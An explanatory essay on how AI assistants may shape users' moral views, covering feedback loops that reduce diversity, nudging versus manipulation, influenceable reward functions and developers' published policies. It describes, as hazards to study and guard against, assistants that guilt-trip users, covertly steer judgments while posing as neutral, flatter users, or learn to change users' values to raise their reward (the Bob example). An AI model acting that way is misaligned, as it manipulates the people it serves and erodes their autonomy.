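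Qiu and colleagues point out that the weight given to each person usually falls as a group grows, so lock-in is less certain for an assistant with millions of users than this suggests. If the assistant gave each of the 100 voters a weight of only 0.01, the result would equal λ₂. The group would then lock in a false belief only if voters gave the assistant's view more weight than even its stated confidence justified. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the assistant learns from other sources. It assumes that every question has a correct answer, which is true of how many murders were prevented but may not be true of what murderers deserve.

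To see how the loop might work with opinions, the researchers had 100 AI agents consult an AI "authority" that knew what all of them thought. One topic was whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The agents began divided, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to one extreme. The same happened with the three other topics. The simulation shows that such a loop can eliminate disagreement, but it is weak evidence about people because all the agents ran on the same small language model and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority.

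Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in a year of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, which is what the researchers expected if the new versions had learned from people influenced by earlier versions. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

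The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The measure also captures what people discuss, not which side they take. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty who both ask about executions may send messages that contain the same concepts.

### Does mirroring keep views diverse?

An assistant that mirrors its users' values should make their moral views less alike, or at least no more alike. A voter who supports the death penalty and a neighbour who opposes it would each hear their own values repeated, so neither would have a reason to move toward the other's view. If most assistants did this, moral views could remain as diverse as they are now.

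Qiu and colleagues reply that adapting an assistant to each person only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula partly supports this. With a single user, it becomes λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so either the user or the assistant must give the other's view more weight than its stated confidence justifies. This is harder to meet than the condition for a large group, but a flattering assistant could meet it by repeating a user's guess with more confidence than she had. The voter and her neighbour would still disagree, but each would be harder to persuade.

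Diversity of moral opinion is not always worth keeping. Slavery once had many respectable defenders, and it is good that it no longer does. If people come to agree because they have all seen better evidence, their judgment has probably improved, but they learn nothing if they agree because an assistant keeps repeating what most of them already thought.

Mirroring and convergence could also happen together on different questions. An assistant may mirror someone's firm view on the death penalty, while someone who has never thought about embryo selection may accept its answer. Society would then stay divided over old controversies but agree too quickly about new ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own users. A company could delay a model update for randomly chosen users, then survey both groups about old and new questions a few months later.

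## How can moral help be kept from becoming manipulation?

An assistant that only repeats its users' views leaves their mistakes in place, so one that improves their judgment must sometimes change their minds, as good friends do. A change of mind alone therefore doesn't show that an assistant has manipulated someone. Philosophers have mostly asked how the person's view changed, while some AI researchers have asked whose values should be used to judge whether the change was good.

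### Informing, arguing, nudging and manipulating

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her father over the steak asks an assistant, a month later, whether she should give up meat altogether, and the assistant's developer would like her to decide to.

The assistant could inform her, for example by describing how farms in her area keep their cattle. It could argue by asking whether she would accept the same treatment for a dog and, if not, what makes a cow different. An argument goes beyond the facts, but she can see what she would have to accept and where she might object.

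The assistant could also nudge her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term in 2008, define a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably changes people's choices without forbidding any option or much changing the economic incentives. For example, if she asks for a list of restaurants, the assistant could put the vegan ones at the top. She could still choose any of the others, but many people won't scroll down to them.

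Or the AI could manipulate her. It has a record of how guilty she felt after shouting at her father, and late one evening it tells her that people who ignore an animal's pain usually hurt their families eventually, too. The claim is baseless, but she is in no state to question it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Cass Sunstein says it is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum stress that manipulation is hidden. Robert Noggle thinks manipulators try to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that they themselves consider faulty, such as guilt they know she doesn't deserve.

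The guilt trip counts as manipulation on all three accounts, but the accounts differ on other cases. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot posed as a neutral coach while it pushed people toward stricter or more lenient judgments. Its hidden aim made it manipulative in Susser and his co-authors' sense, even if each of its questions was reasonable. On Sunstein's account it might not be manipulative, because people had to think about the acts. Noggle's account is hard to apply, since it is unclear whether a chatbot has its own standards for what people should feel. We would probably have to use its developer's standards instead.

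Appealing to emotion isn't always manipulative. A film of a slaughterhouse would upset the woman, but distress may be a fitting response to what happens there. If the assistant instead used her loneliness to make her agree, it would be relying on a feeling that has nothing to do with how cattle are treated.

Nudges are the most disputed case. Defenders point out that the woman can still choose any restaurant, and that one of them has to be listed first. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that nudges which exploit flaws in people's reasoning reduce their control over their own choices, even when every option stays open. This objection is stronger for moral advice than for pensions. A nudge can get someone to save enough for retirement without thinking about it, and she will still have the money when she retires. A nudge toward the vegan restaurant may spare some cattle, but it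 gives the woman no reason to think about them. If the assistant told her why it had ordered the list that way, she could at least decide whether she agreed.

### Why no advisor is neutral

Now suppose the developer has no view about meat and wants the assistant to be neutral. In a few hundred words, it can't cover everything about the cattle, the climate, her health, farmers' livelihoods and her father. Whatever comes first may affect how she reads the rest. The assistant also has to choose between words such as "killed" and "processed". If it asks a question instead of answering hers, the question draws her attention to one consideration and away from others. If it declines to discuss the matter, she is left with her existing habits, which in her family favour meat.

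Giving equal space to both sides doesn't solve this, because someone must decide what the sides are. In its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI gives the example of a user who once said she was a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits deference to government agencies. In the good answer, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model reports what supporters and critics say. In the bad answer, it describes the decision in hostile terms because of her politics.

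That works well for a dispute with two recognised camps. But an American assistant that gave the cases for and against slavery in 1850 would have seemed balanced to many people. On meat, an assistant might present the farmers' case and the animal advocates' case and leave out a view the woman might have settled on, that eating animals is acceptable but most current farming is not.

Even without a neutral option, some kinds of influence are worse than others. A developer can randomise the order of the considerations so that it doesn't push everyone the same way. The developer can also test the assistant on pairs of imaginary users who differ only in which way they lean, and check that each is given the best objection to their own view. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI has a related goal that no user should have to wonder whether the answer would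 have been better without personalisation. Researchers could check this by asking the same question with and without the user's history. Such tests would catch tailoring but miss a slant that is the same for everyone.

### When changing the user raises the score

An assistant can also come to change people's values without anyone wanting it to, because of how its developers score it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) explains why. Researchers usually represent what a person wants by a fixed reward function, which gives every action a number, and train a system to earn the highest total. In the paper's model, the reward function can change. At each step t the person is in a cognitive state, θₜ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward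 function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another.

In one example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently values each exposure at −100, but exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each one at +100. Suppose he values being left alone at 0 in both states, and the system acts five times.

| Policy | Scored by Bob's earlier values | Scored by the values he would have later | Scored by the values he holds at each step |
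|---|---|---|---|
| Serve his current values: leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change his values first: show him conspiracy theories every time | −500 | +500 | +300 |

Bob's earlier values favour leaving him alone, and his later values favour converting him. In the last column, the first exposure costs 100 because Bob still dislikes it, and the other four earn 100 each:

−100 + (4 × 100) = 300

A system that maximised this total would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although nobody told it to and he would have objected. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every set of values the person could come to hold. More data about Bob would not settle which column to use, even if it made all these numbers exact.

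They argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to using the last column, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. They think many ways of training chatbots on human feedback have similar flaws. This shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that any particular chatbot has learned to act on it. A system gains from changing a person only if it influences that person for long enough. With Bob, the change loses 100 points over one step, breaks even over two and gains points over three or more. A chatbot trained only on ratings of single answers has less to gain from changing people, though it can still gain by flattering them.

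The same numbers also fit a story in which the influence looks good. John, the man in Klincewicz's example who knowingly holds that Chinese people do not count, might value every conversation that challenged his racism at −100 while he held it and at +100 once he had abandoned it. His table would then be identical to Bob's. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. Whatever makes John's change better than Bob's must therefore come from outside the table. John's change might be better because his new view of Chinese people is true, or because the system changed his mind by honest means.

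### Whose values should count?

Using the person's earlier values would protect Bob, but it would also leave John a racist. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient called Charlie initially wants. If Charlie endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

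Judging an AI assistant by the user's earlier values doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate living as a poet. By his earlier values, the assistant should push him anyway. A student who thinks she ought to devote her life to the poor could be in the same position.

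Judging an influence by the person's later values has the opposite fault, because almost any influence that leaves the person satisfied would pass. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, which would leave her happy with fast food. Similarly, an assistant could talk the woman out of caring about cattle. She would then enjoy the steak and her father's company without guilt, and rate the assistant highly.

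A natural compromise is to count the values a person would endorse on reflection. By itself this doesn't help Bob, since a convinced conspiracy theorist may reflect for hours and end up more convinced. The philosopher Christman suggested a stricter test based on how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is the person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. John might look back on a series of arguments he was free to reject and have no objection. The woman would presumably object if she learned that the assistant had used her guilt about her father.

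This is the most attractive standard, but it is hard to measure. Nobody can observe what she would have resisted, and if she answers now, the assistant has already influenced her. Sharma and colleagues offer some help by distinguishing passing preferences from values, the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. If the woman gives up meat because she has always hated cruelty, her new verdict may fit her values better than the old one did. But this distinction doesn't help with John, whose racism may be one of his deeper principles.

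The remaining option is to allow only changes that both the earlier and the later self would accept. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of this kind, which rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. It would protect Bob, but it would also block John's improvement, because his earlier self would reject it. An AI could still tell people a lot. If the woman wrongly thinks that local cattle graze outdoors, she would want to know the truth both before and after learning it. But the objective would rule out changes of heart that many people are proud of and that their earlier selves would have dreaded.

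Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in every one. Some led to undesirable influence, and others were so restrictive that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled the question.

One way to permit more growth is to ask whether John's present and later selves would both approve of the method, rather than the result. John rejects the conclusion that Chinese people matter as much as he does, but he might agree to hear the best case for it, and his later self could approve of that conversation too. If he refuses, an assistant can respect that and still decline to help him act on his prejudice.

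People sometimes decide in advance which of their conflicting wishes an assistant should follow. Suppose that in January the woman tells her assistant not to help her order factory-farmed meat, and in March she asks it to book a steakhouse. OpenAI's current rule for a similar case is to remind the user of the earlier instruction and then let them decide. In the Spec's example, a user who has asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse asks for a chocolate cake. The model checks whether he means to make an exception, and orders the cake if he does. Clubic adds that if he wants cupcakes for his child's class, the model should not check with him first.

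Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. That seems right for a moral commitment, which people often make because they expect to be tempted. But a woman who changed her mind after two months of thought would face the same obstacle as one who was merely hungry. She could allow for this in January by choosing a waiting period, which would probably outlast a passing appetite.

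### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Developers can limit an assistant's influence without first deciding whose values count. Most of the evidence on how well this works is indirect, because researchers have measured the influence more often than they have tried to prevent it.

One safeguard is to disclose the assistant's values. Disclosure seems to protect individual users very little, since biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes even when researchers had warned them. It is more useful to someone choosing an assistant for a school or hospital. An assistant can also disclose what it has assumed about its user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the current Model Spec in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if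 it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The experiment by Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas provides some evidence that such corrections are informative, because people's edits improved predictions of their moral choices.

A chatbot could also present several viewpoints. If it made the best case for each side, the effects might cancel out, but Lyu and colleagues did not test a chatbot that argued for both. In their first study, the one-sided chatbots did not clearly weaken the opposite inclination, so a two-sided one might strengthen both inclinations. People would then find the dilemmas harder, which could be an improvement if they had been overlooking something.

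An assistant that withholds its verdict on contested questions can still influence people. The assistants in the experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values, but people still gave their own interests more weight just after talking to them. Withholding a verdict can also do harm, as it would to a woman whose husband beats her. It is easier to defend when well-informed people disagree because their values differ.

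An assistant could ask for the user's own view before giving advice. The evidence that this makes people harder to sway is mixed. In the kidney experiments by Chan and colleagues, fake AI assessments had no detectable effect on people who had already made ten choices. But the advice that Landes, Francis and Everett tested changed judgments people had already given, and about a third of the participants in the study by Tamura and colleagues reversed theirs. Perhaps a rule that someone has already applied several times is harder to change than a single hesitant answer. Asking first also gives a sycophantic assistant a view to agree with. The clearest advantage of asking first is that it leaves a record of what the user thought before the conversation, which they can look back at later.

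A delayed check would involve asking her some weeks later whether she still stands by her new view. This would catch a change that lasted only as long as the conversation, but it would miss many others, because the shifts Lyu and colleagues measured lasted at least two weeks. The check would be stricter if someone other than the assistant's developer ran it, reminded her of her original view and showed her what the assistant had said. Nobody seems to have tried this with moral advice.

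Developers could also stop training chatbots on users' immediate approval, because users more often approve of conversations that could distort their judgment. A common method is to fit a "preference model" to people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes scored the answer with more potential to disempower the user higher.

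Developers can ask users a month later how good the advice was, but it is safer to use these delayed ratings to check a finished system than to train the system to raise them. Training on them could reduce the incentive to flatter people while increasing the incentive to change what they approve of. In Bob's example, converting him lowers the system's reward over one step but raises it over a longer period. The woman could also write down her aims before she starts. If she is delighted with the assistant a year later but has abandoned everything on her list, someone should look at the conversations.

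### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's policy on influence has changed a good deal since 2024. The first version of the Model Spec, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would stop a model from arguing with someone who asked it to. By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help people make their own best decisions without pursuing an agenda to steer them.

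The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as organised around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that human agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

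OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think again. For example, the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to act as though the user has already made a decision, even if it predicts that the user will eventually make it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal follows the same rule, since the surgeon sees the corrected prediction and then decides for himself.

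Objectivity remains the default. According to Infobae, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This rules out adopting a user's politics unasked, which is a form of sycophancy.

Other rules are firmer. OpenAI (2025) said in the October 2025 version that it would not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these "red lines" have not changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section, added that month, discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Developers and users cannot override this section. By discouraging isolation, it may also protect people's moral judgment, because friends can notice a change in someone's views that she has missed.

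Users are least protected in apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A church or an animal rights group can ask for an adviser with its own outlook, which is reasonable if users know whose adviser it is. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, developers' instructions ranked above users' instructions, and users typically saw only the messages meant for them, so they may not know. OpenAI promised transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but it encouraged outside developers to do the same without requiring it. The ban on manipulation covers outside developers' apps too, though a merely one-sided adviser might not count as manipulative.

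Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the philosophers' definitions. Under it, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test is useful for the guilt trip about the woman's father, which would stop working once the assistant explained it to her.

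Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested moral and political questions and generally not to volunteer its opinions, but also to avoid false balance when the evidence is clear. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, which is the hardest standard to measure.

This restraint is in some tension with Anthropic's wish for Claude to be a good and wise agent. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, want people to discover their own values, and contrast this with training assistants to embody predetermined "good" ones. The two aims are compatible if Claude acts on its values without pressing them on anyone. But an assistant that in some sense cares about animals may still bring them up more often than one that doesn't, so the woman would hear more about the cattle.

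Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has followed a rule than whether it has used good judgment, but a model with good judgment might do better in cases the rules don't cover.

Both documents describe the companies' aims. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec. Sharma and colleagues classified 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, before Anthropic published its constitution, so their results can't show how well Claude follows it.

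### Checking from outside

An independent auditor could measure value shifts by randomly giving people different versions of an assistant, or none, and later testing them on unfamiliar dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues found large effects with about 60 people per group, but they had built their chatbots to argue for one side. An ordinary assistant would probably have a much smaller effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, an auditor would need about 1,600 people per group, a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

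Developers could run this test themselves, but they have a stake in the result, particularly if the shift makes people more satisfied with the product. Outsiders would need the developer's help, since only the developer can give randomly chosen users a different version of its model. They would also need permission from some users to read their conversations.

The auditor could not judge from the measurements alone whether a shift was good. If users cared more about animals after a year, they might have learned something about farming, or the assistant might have worn them down. To help separate these explanations, the auditor could read the conversations and check whether the assistant's factual claims were true, whether it gave the best objections to its own suggestions, and whether it kept returning to the subject after a user had asked it to stop.
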